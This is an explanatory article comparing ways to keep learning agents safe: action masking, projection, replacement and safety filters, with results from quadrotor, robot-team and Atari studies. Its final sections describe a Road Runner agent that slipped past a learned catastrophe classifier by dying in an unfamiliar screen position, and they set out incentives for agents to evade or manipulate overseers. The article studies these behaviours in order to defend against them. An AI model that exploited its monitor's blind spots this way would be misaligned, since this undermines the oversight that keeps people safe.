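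$\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $J$ is the expected total reward, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The formula is valid only if the recorded actions follow the policy's own probabilities.

For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. In the thrust example, an ordinary proposal one standard deviation from the mean gives 5 or −5. If the overseer replaces 0.9 with a random −0.4, and the record shows −0.4, the derivative is −22.5. This record therefore pulls on the policy 4.5 times as hard as the ordinary proposal, although the policy would almost never have drawn −0.4. This happens often under random replacement, because substitutes far from the mean keep entering the data.

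*Off-policy* algorithms reuse old data, including data from other policies. Many of them learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the long-run value of each action. An update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This works for any executed action, whoever chose it. The learner can also record the proposal, in which case it treats the overseer as part of the environment and learns what happens when it proposes 0.9.

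With discrete masking, the agent proposes only permitted actions, so the question does not arise. The same update takes its maximum over only the permitted actions, so the learned values never depend on an action that the overseer would forbid.

### How the benchmark worked

In one task, Krasowski and colleagues had the agent balance an inverted pendulum. In the other, it had to keep a quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for how fast the tilt changes.

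For each task, they computed the continuous equivalent of the water tank's winning region, allowing for any disturbance within fixed limits. An action is safe if every state it might lead to at the next step lies in that region. Inequalities of the form $Cx\le q$ describe the region, each corresponding to one flat face. The possible next states form a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape that a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of direction vectors define. The safety check is then

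$$Cc+|CG|\mathbf{1}\le q,$$

where the first term locates the centre relative to each face, and the second adds the furthest distance that the zonotope extends toward it.

The comparison covered five algorithm variants, each trained with ten random seeds. Two were versions of PPO, one choosing actions from a continuous range and the other from a discrete list. The other three were off-policy: deep Q-network (DQN), which uses discrete actions, and TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), which use continuous ones. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

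### Which method did best

All three safety methods kept the quadrotor safe throughout. Without an overseer, the violation rate after training was 94% for continuous PPO, 95% for TD3 and 96% for SAC, though discrete PPO had no violations in its final trials.

The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between the methods. TD3, for example, scored −0.07 whether it used projection, random replacement, masking or no overseer. The quadrotor scores varied more. The scores below are from agents that recorded their proposed actions without a penalty. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps in which the overseer changed the action.

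| Algorithm | Projection | Random replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.15 |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.16 |

With SAC, random replacement scored −0.15 and changed 5% of actions, while projection scored −0.20 and changed 52%. Across all five variants, replacement had the highest average reward during training.

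Krasowski and colleagues report an "intervention rate" for masking, but they calculate it from the size of the permitted set relative to its size at the hover point, so it is not comparable to a count of changed actions. The finding that replacement intervened least therefore applies only to the comparison between replacement and projection.

The incentive described above may explain why the projection agents triggered the overseer so often. Krasowski and colleagues also observed that projecting an action to the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the permitted set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the method needed a fallback. They do not recommend projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller to build it from.

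The average ranking did not hold for every learning algorithm. Masking did best with TD3, and projection beat both random replacement and masking with continuous PPO. The choice of substitute action also mattered. Using a failsafe controller instead of random replacement raised continuous PPO's score from −0.39 to −0.27 but lowered discrete PPO's from −0.13 to −0.34. Some gaps are also small relative to the spread of the results. Discrete PPO's scores under random replacement and masking differ by 0.12, but their standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.14.

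The choice of record made a large difference to the on-policy algorithm and almost none to the off-policy ones. These are the quadrotor results under random replacement:

| Record | PPO, discrete | PPO, continuous | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 (2%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.11 (0%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
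| Executed action | −0.42 (82%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.38 (32%) | −0.36 (41%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

When PPO recorded the executed action, it kept proposing unsafe actions in more than 80% of steps even after training. Averaged over the five variants, recording executed actions improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement moves the action further, to places the policy is less likely to have gone. But PPO also did worse with projection when it recorded executed actions. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 this way, compared with about −0.06 when it recorded its proposals. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

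### Penalties for triggering the overseer

On average, recording the proposal with a penalty gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and it also led to the fewest interventions. A small constant penalty was enough. For discrete PPO under projection, it cut the share of changed actions from 46% to 2% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.24. With the failsafe controller, the share fell from 41% to 1% and the score rose from −0.34 to −0.19.

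Fewer interventions do not always mean better flying. For continuous PPO with the failsafe controller, the penalty cut interventions from 27% to 8%, but the score fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31. A penalty changes what the agent maximises, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that on other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning or fail altogether.

A constant penalty also treats a near miss like a reckless proposal. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, instead subtracted an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

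$$r^{\alpha}=r-\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2.$$

If $\alpha=1$ and the safe limit is 0.5, a proposal of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.01 and a proposal of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.16. Such a penalty makes sense for a *safety filter* (in control engineering, a component that passes safe actions through and overrides unsafe ones) because the one used here makes the smallest correction that it can verify as safe. The penalty distinguishes between proposals that the filter would turn into the same action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this loss of information action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

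Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so perfect tracking would have broken the rule. With the filter active during both training and testing, the penalty weights 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 gave average returns of 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4 out of a possible 250. These differences are no larger than the standard deviations of about 14. The weight had a clearer effect on smoothness, as a measure of how abruptly the controls changed fell from 9.4 at weight 0.1 to 3.0 at weight 100.

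The pattern was similar on a real drone, which flew each controller five times. With penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the returns were 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 out of 375, and the measure of abruptness fell from 234.8 to 154.0. With a heavy penalty, the drone flew more calmly but followed the path a little less closely. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none.

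### Whether a better-fitting permitted set changes the ranking

Masking had a serious handicap for continuous actions, so the benchmark results do not establish that a drone learns better from corrections than from a permitted set. The method requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full action range. If thrusts from −0.2 to 0.8 are safe, the largest such box runs from −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes 60% of the safe range. If only thrusts from 0.1 to 0.8 are safe, perhaps because the drone is falling, no such box exists. Replacement and projection do not need the box, so they avoid this source of over-conservatism.

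Discrete masking checks each action separately, so the box cannot explain the discrete results. Masking still scored lower than random replacement, at −0.25 versus −0.13 for PPO and −0.15 versus −0.05 for DQN. Random replacement may have done better because it makes the agent explore more widely, but the benchmark did not test this. The masking scores also vary enough that the gap could be partly chance.

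Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed the box. Their *ray mask* allows any convex permitted set (one with no dents or holes) for which an algorithm can find the centre and the boundary. It moves each proposal along a straight line toward the centre $c$ of that set:

$$a^r=c+\frac{\lambda_{\mathbb{A}^r}(a)}{\lambda_{\mathbb{A}}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

The two $\lambda$ terms are the distances from $c$, in the direction of the proposal, to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full range. For safe thrusts from −0.2 to 0.8, the centre $c$ is 0.3. A proposal of 1 becomes 0.8, a proposal of −1 becomes −0.2, and a proposal of 0 becomes about 0.18. The mask changes nearly every proposal, but the agent can still reach every permitted action, and different proposals always lead to different actions.

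The *generator mask* requires the set of permitted actions to be a zonotope. The agent chooses how far to move along each of the zonotope's direction vectors, and the mask adds these moves together to get the action. A third method, the *distributional mask*, truncates the policy's action distribution to the permitted set.

The experiments compared these masks with random replacement on four tasks, using PPO and ten seeds. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk without exceeding a power limit. The second column gives the average share of the action range that the agent may use.

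| Task | Permitted share | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | about 8% | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

With better-fitting sets, masking did about as well as random replacement on both quadrotors and much better on the other two tasks. This changes the ranking for continuous PPO, where masking had come last, but other changes may have contributed. The agent now controlled two separate thrusts, and Stolz and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. When they restricted the permitted set to a box on the 2D quadrotor, the calculation often had no solution, because tilt depends on the difference between the thrusts and lift on their sum. They did not test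 projection or any off-policy algorithm, so it is unclear whether masking would come first if the full benchmark were repeated.

The Seeker result also depends on the test procedure. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training, when it drew its actions at random, but it performed worse in deployment, where it always took its most probable action.

The Walker2D results suggest that a strict permitted set, which forbade 92% of the action range, reduced the robot's walking performance only slightly. Without the power limit, PPO scored 2,178, about 12% more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions would have met the limit. The exact loss is uncertain because the spread between runs was around 1,000 points for both methods.

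Truncation is the closest continuous equivalent of showing an agent a permitted set, but it is harder to train with. PPO has to calculate how much more or less likely a new policy makes each recorded action. Suppose an update moves the centre of the bell curve in the thrust example from 0.5 to 0.6. Without truncation, the density at a thrust of 0.4 falls to 0.69 times its earlier value. But the share of the curve within the safe range also falls, from 50% to 31%, so truncation scales up what remains by more than before, and the action becomes 1.11 times as likely. Stolz and colleagues left out this rescaling in 2024 because it was too hard to calculate for their sets.

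In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) estimate the missing factor by fitting one box inside the permitted set and another around it. The true factor lies between the values for the two boxes, so they take a weighted average of those values. For sets with gaps or dents, they use several boxes. They report significant improvements on three tasks and argue that the earlier shortcut had severely degraded performance. The 2024 comparison may therefore have understated how well truncation can perform.

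Drawing an action from a truncated curve can also be slow. The 2024 version used a random walk through the permitted set, and training it on Walker2D would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for PPO without a mask. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) uses an allow/deny check, and the agent redraws until an action passes. As with the staircase robot, this gives the same probabilities as masking. But a policy that puts 1% of its probability on permitted actions needs 100 draws on average and can get stuck, so the method also trains the agent to propose permitted actions more often. The 2025 truncation method limits the delay by switching to the random walk after a fixed number of redraws. A controller that issues 50 commands a second, like the one in the simulated figure-eight, needs such a limit.

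## What a robot has learned when its safety filter is removed

The quadrotor comparisons tested most policies together with the overseer they had trained under. Because the overseer catches its mistakes, such a policy can be safe without having learned to act safely. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a correcting safety filter and a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). No robot collided during training, but without the filter the same robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

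That figure comes from one demanding setting, with three robots, four obstacles and 300 test episodes. Each robot is a disc with a 15 cm radius in a 10 by 10 metre arena. The robots start evenly spaced on a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side, so they all have to cross the middle, where the obstacles are. They choose their accelerations 20 times a second and sense only what is within 3 metres. In an easier version of the task, they choose their velocities directly.

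Removing the filter would save computation and communication. The filter is a central program that needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and its number of constraints grows with the square of the team size. For 20 robots, computing one correction takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. A trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

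The filter uses *control barrier functions*, which measure how far the robots are from entering a safety margin. For two robots, the barrier $h$ is the distance between their centres minus the sum of their radii and a margin. The filter requires

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant. The robots may therefore approach each other, but only at a speed proportional to the distance left. Each such requirement $c$ becomes a linear inequality on the team's joint action $u$, and the filter finds the closest action to the proposal $u^{\text{raw}}$ that satisfies all of them:

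$$\min_u \tfrac12\lVert u-u^{\text{raw}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to } a_c^{T}u\ge b_c \text{ for every } c.$$

This is action projection for a whole team. A robot that controls only its acceleration may already be moving too fast to satisfy every inequality, so in that version the filter is allowed to violate one for a large penalty.

### How corrections hide the cost of a mistake

Suppose a single robot drives straight toward a wall and chooses its speed. It is 20 cm from the edge of a 7.5 cm safety margin, so $h=0.2$ metres. With $\alpha=3$ per second, the filter allows speeds up to $3\times0.2=0.6$ metres per second. The robot earns reward for progress toward the wall, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds.

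| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Progress with the filter | Progress without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 3 cm | 6 cm |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 3 cm | 10 cm |

The last three proposals have the same consequences while the filter is on. This is called *action aliasing*. The filter maps several proposals to one executed action, so the robot cannot learn from experience which of them is better. With the filter, $h$ shrinks by at most 15% per step and never reaches zero. SAC learns a value for each proposal, so the value it learns for "2.0" is that of a gentle approach. Without the filter, a robot that keeps driving at 2 metres per second hits the wall on the third step.

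Gadipudi and colleagues identify another cause in the training data. Because the filter prevents close approaches, the robots rarely or never encounter the states just before a collision. Without the filter, a small error can lead the policy into such a state, and it hasn't learned how to get out.

The experiments suggest how much each cause matters. When Gadipudi and colleagues replaced SAC with a method that avoids aliasing by learning only from executed actions, the collision rate fell from 98.3% to 8.0%. But when they put 16 robots in the arena, both methods led to a collision in every episode. They attribute this to the lack of crowded, dangerous states in the data.

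### The filter as part of the environment or of the policy

A designer could try to avoid aliasing by giving the learning algorithm information about the filter. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to set up the learning problem. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm estimates the value of each proposal and learns the filter's effects from experience. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm estimates the value of executed actions only, and calculates how changing the proposal would affect the executed action.

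Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated value. In the wall example, treating the filter as part of the environment gives a value curve that is flat above 0.6. The slope at 1.2 is therefore zero, so these algorithms don't train a policy that proposes 1.2 to slow down.

Treating the filter as part of the policy brings in the filter's own formula, $\Phi(u)=\min(u,0.6)$. By the chain rule, the slope is

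$$\frac{dQ}{du}=\frac{dQ}{d\Phi}\cdot\frac{d\Phi}{du}.$$

The last factor is 1 for proposals below 0.6 and 0 for proposals above it, so the slope at 1.2 is again zero, even if the algorithm has an exact measure of how good each executed speed is. With several action dimensions, only the part of the slope perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears, so the policy can still improve along the boundary. More of the slope disappears at a corner, where several constraints apply at once.

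Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For some algorithms with random policies, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), even the individual updates are identical. The updates differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. With the filter in the environment, these algorithms follow the slope of a learned value curve, which is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope for the policy to improve. They expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy, because the zero in the filter's derivative is exact.

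The filter was always on in these tests. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles (Seeker) and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each TD3 score below is the average over seven training runs, and for each remedy the table shows the result at the best of four strengths. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
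|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, treating the filter as part of the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks. Some of those training runs never converged.

The penalty is the proportional one from the drone experiments. The *distance loss* acts directly on the policy and pulls each unsafe proposal toward its correction. In the wall example, it would pull 1.2 down to 0.6 and no further. The *penalty critic*, which Markgraf and colleagues introduced, is an extra network that predicts the total of all future corrections. It can move a proposal further into the safe set if that avoids later corrections. The critic did better than the distance loss on balancing and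 on the building, where safe actions also tend to serve the task, but worse on Seeker, where the best route passes close to the obstacles.

With the better of these two remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy scored higher on three tasks than treating it as part of the environment with a penalty. It scored slightly lower on the quadrotor, but Markgraf and colleagues found the two comparable in statistical tests. The policy approach took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

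### How much a policy depends on its filter

The number of corrections a policy needs is some indication of how it would behave without the filter. On Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor, TD3 with the filter in the environment needed about 194 corrections per episode, and the strongest penalty reduced this to 46. However, a policy that needs fewer corrections is not necessarily safe.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured dependence on the filter directly by switching it off for simulated drones they had trained to fly a figure-eight. Returns are again out of 250 and do not count broken constraints.

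| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Drones trained with a light penalty had learned to fly only with the filter on. Those trained with a heavy penalty no longer needed the filter to track the path, but they still needed it for safety. All the policies broke constraints once the filter was off, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The best path extended beyond the permitted area, so the drones also had a constant incentive to leave that area.

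### Using corrections as examples

Gadipudi and colleagues' repair has a part for each of the two causes. To avoid aliasing, they use *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which learns from the executed action $u^{\text{safe}}$ and ignores the proposal. IQL estimates the value $Q$ of each executed action and the value $V$ of the situation. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to reproduce the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. In simplified form, it minimises the average of

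$$e^{\beta(Q-V)}\,\lVert \pi-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions. If the robot near the wall proposes 2.0, the record shows 0.6, and the policy learns to propose 0.6. IQL never has to estimate what 2.0 would have been worth.

Recording executed actions made PPO worse in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, but IQL is off-policy, so it doesn't have this problem.

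To fill the gap in the data, the robots also learn to imitate the filter in dangerous states they never enter. At each update, the training program generates 256 states. In about 40% of them, robots are within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and are heading toward it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. In each state, a simple controller proposes heading for the goal, the filter corrects that proposal, and the policy trains to copy the result. A correction is more useful here than a bare refusal because it shows the robot what to do instead.

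Gadipudi and colleagues tested each part separately. The percentages are the share of episodes with a collision, without the filter.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Imitation alone | 0% | 2.0% |
| IQL and imitation | 0% | 7.0% |

The robots' safety comes mostly from imitating the filter. With imitation, even SAC had no collisions in the training setting, despite aliasing. Imitation alone was also the safest method with 16 robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. Learning from reward makes the robots better at their task but somewhat less safe. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the weight on imitation to a fifth, the share of robots reaching their goals in the training setting rose from 93.4% to 97.9%,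 but collisions in the 16-robot setting rose from 7% to 36%.

### From training loss to collision risk

The imitation loss measures how far the policy is from the filter's corrections, and Gadipudi and colleagues prove that this distance limits how unsafe the policy can be. Let $e$ be the distance between the policy's action and the correction in some state. Let $\nu_c$ be the amount by which the policy's action violates constraint $c$, which for the robot near the wall is its excess over the speed limit. Then

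$$\nu_c\le \lVert a_c\rVert\,e+\epsilon_c,$$

where $\lVert a_c\rVert$ is 1 for walls and obstacles and $\sqrt2$ for pairs of robots. The last term is the correction's own violation, which is zero for robots that choose their velocity and are outside the safety margins.

For these robots, the excess also limits how quickly the barrier can fall in a time step $\Delta t$:

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_c.$$

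If the excess never goes above some value $\bar\nu$, a robot that starts outside the margin always keeps $h\ge-\bar\nu/\alpha$. Suppose the robot near the wall always drives 0.2 metres per second faster than the limit. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot slows down and comes to rest at $h=-0.2/3$, about 6.7 cm into the 7.5 cm margin. It would never touch the wall at any excess below 0.225 metres per second.

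A trained policy has no guaranteed maximum excess, only a small average one on the generated states. To turn this into a probability, the proof has to assume *coverage*: the robots must not visit any kind of state more than $C$ times as often as the training program generates it. The probability of violating constraint $c$ by more than its margin $\rho_c$ at any given step is then at most

$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha\rho_c)^2}.$$

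This bound is loose. For five robots among four obstacles, the typical excess on the generated states was about 0.05 metres per second, and the measured value of $C$ for walls and obstacles was at most 0.83. These values give a bound of roughly 4% per obstacle per step. Summed over an episode, the bound passes 100% after about 25 steps, or just over a second, and then gives no information. In the tests, only 0.7% of episodes had a collision.

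The loss is more useful as a warning sign. Across 21 policies for robots that choose their velocity, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86. For robots that choose their acceleration, the proof needs an extra allowance for the time between commands. That allowance can use up almost the whole margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests for those robots.

### How the repaired policies performed alone

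The policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings with one or three robots. The true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1%. *CBF-RL*, an earlier method that trains with a filter and adds penalties to the reward, produced policies that collided in up to 44% of episodes with local sensing.

The robots were less safe when they observed the whole arena than when they had only local sensing. With three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the whole arena collided in 7.3% of episodes when choosing velocities and 8.3% when choosing accelerations. Robots with these policies cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. Robots with local sensing waited instead, and about 5% to 7% of them did not reach their goals.

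Policies trained with three robots also worked in larger teams, with no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 robots and random starting points, 3.3% of episodes had a collision. The version that chooses velocities did worse, with collisions in 16.3% of episodes with 16 robots. One policy, trained with full information and eight obstacles, collided in 98% of episodes despite the repair.

In 17 of 18 flights with real drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening because the policy had steered them into each other.

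### The case for keeping the filter

A policy that depends on the filter may not be a problem if the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training under a suitable filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof uses the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, which corresponds to the winning region of a shield. A *perfect* filter $\phi$ leaves an action unchanged if it keeps the agent in this set and otherwise replaces it with one that does, so the filter is maximally permissive.

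The theorem assumes that

- a perfect filter exists, and the agent starts every training episode inside the safe set;
- the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- the rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the robot never leaves the safe set during training. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, provided it still explores enough. If the resulting policy is optimal with the filter, the policy and filter together do as well as the best policy that is always safe.

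The core of the proof is short. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so

$$\max_{a}\,Q(s,\phi(s,a))=\max_{a\text{ safe}}Q(s,a).$$

When the filter caps the robot's speed at 0.6 near the wall, the best result over all requested speeds is the same as the best result over speeds up to 0.6.

The equation holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, whether that is an emergency stop or the closest safe speed. Its right-hand side is the same choice that a permitted set would offer, so in the limit permission and correction allow equally good behaviour. An agent can still learn that behaviour more easily under one than the other, as the difference in quadrotor scores shows.

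The theorem is consistent with the 98% collision rate because its guarantee applies only if the same filter stays on after training. A policy that proposes 2 metres per second at every wall can be optimal with the filter on and still crash when it is removed.

A perfect filter is also hard to build. Oh and colleagues tested learned approximations on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs per method. One version simulated up to 100 steps ahead and let the car act freely only if it could still come to a safe stop. It had no violations in either task. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than SAC without a filter. Both versions earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC.

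In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk without entering protected areas. With a learned filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of a policy trained without a filter. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the learned filter is only approximately perfect.

An agent should train with the filter it will use. On a car-circling task, a policy trained with the filter scored 19.2, while one given the filter only after training scored 9.0. Zhang and colleagues did not test what their trained policies do without the filter. Keeping the filter avoids that question, but it requires more computing, and an opponent may learn to provoke overrides.

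### Whether a mask would leave a safer policy

None of the studies cited here trains a policy with an action mask and then runs it without one. Masking avoids aliasing, at least with discrete actions, because the agent never proposes a forbidden action and so never gets credit for one. But masking doesn't teach the agent that forbidden actions are bad.

The robot at the top of the staircase had a policy that gave "forward" a weight of 0.5. The masking formula leaves that weight out, so training at the staircase has no direct effect on it. If the robot learns that left is best, its weights for left, right and stop might become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If someone then removes the mask, forward has a probability of $0.5/1.5$, or one in three. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a neural network also carries over what it learned in other states. If driving forward usually works well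 elsewhere, the robot could be more likely to go down the stairs.

When actions are continuous, removing the mask could change even safe behaviour. A ray mask moves nearly every proposal toward the centre of the permitted set, so the policy learns proposals that are right only after this shift.

A mask also keeps the robot out of dangerous states, so its training data would still lack them. Gadipudi and colleagues' imitation method might work here too, since a designer could generate dangerous states and train the policy to give forbidden actions a low probability. The permitted set would label every action at once, but it would not show which safe action best gets the robot out of danger.

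## Learners and opponents that exploit an overseer

Most of the overseers described so far are computed from explicit safety rules. For many tasks, nobody can write the rule down, but a person can recognise a dangerous action on sight. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person block such actions in three Atari games for about four hours, then trained a classifier to take over. In one game, the agent learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

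While the person was in charge, the game ran slowly enough for them to check every frame. The researchers stored each state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it, then trained a neural network to reproduce these decisions. This network, the Blocker, scores each proposed action and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the method starts with a low threshold and raises it only as far as the agent needs to learn the game.

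Blocking meant something different in each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a blocked action | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | The Blocker executes "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The Blocker executes the same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 1 death per 10,000 frames |

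Pong and Space Invaders used corrections, while Road Runner used an allow/deny check. The Blocker in Road Runner always allowed the action with the lowest score, so the agent had at least one move. The results do not show which response works better, because the catastrophes in Road Runner were also more varied and harder to recognise. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died about once every 200 frames.

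### How the Road Runner agent got past the classifier

In the game Road Runner, the agent plays a bird that runs from a coyote and collects points. If it dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of that level and earns more than it would on Level 2. Learning agents often discover this trick, and an early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing it.

After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

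The agent could do this without knowing anything about the classifier. It only had to die in an unusual place by chance, and the extra points made it more likely to return. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The Pong Blocker was much harder to get past. It stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers applied it to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A fixed zone on the screen is far easier to recognise than all the ways of dying in Road Runner.

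Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the block and relying on a large penalty. These agents kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, this happened because of forgetting. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer receives the penalty, and later updates can make the mistake likely again. In one agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

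### The cost of the person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that the person must spend as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

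Overseeing a more careful agent takes much more human time. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the places where it could fall, and watching them would take a person at least a year.

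The agent's response to being blocked can also limit what the classifier learns. In Space Invaders, the person blocked shots at the left barrier, and the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the person had few chances to block shots at them. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect enough examples this way, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

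### A model of chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of when a learner will adapt to its overseer. Their model adds one function to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s),$$

the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, this is simply $\pi(a|s)$. For the staircase robot whose overseer corrects "forward" to "stop", $P_A$ gives stop a probability of 0.6, although the policy gives it 0.1. The masking formula is another special case. The function can also depend on the agent's whole policy, which covers an overseer that inspects the agent or simulates it before letting it act.

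A learner can gain from taking $P_A$ into account in two ways. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it can get more reward by moving to states where the overseer changes its actions less, such as the top corner in Road Runner. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it can get more reward by shaping its policy so that the overseer does not intervene in the current state. Despite its name, the policy incentive can be useful. For example, a drone responds to it when it stops proposing unsafe thrusts to avoid a penalty.

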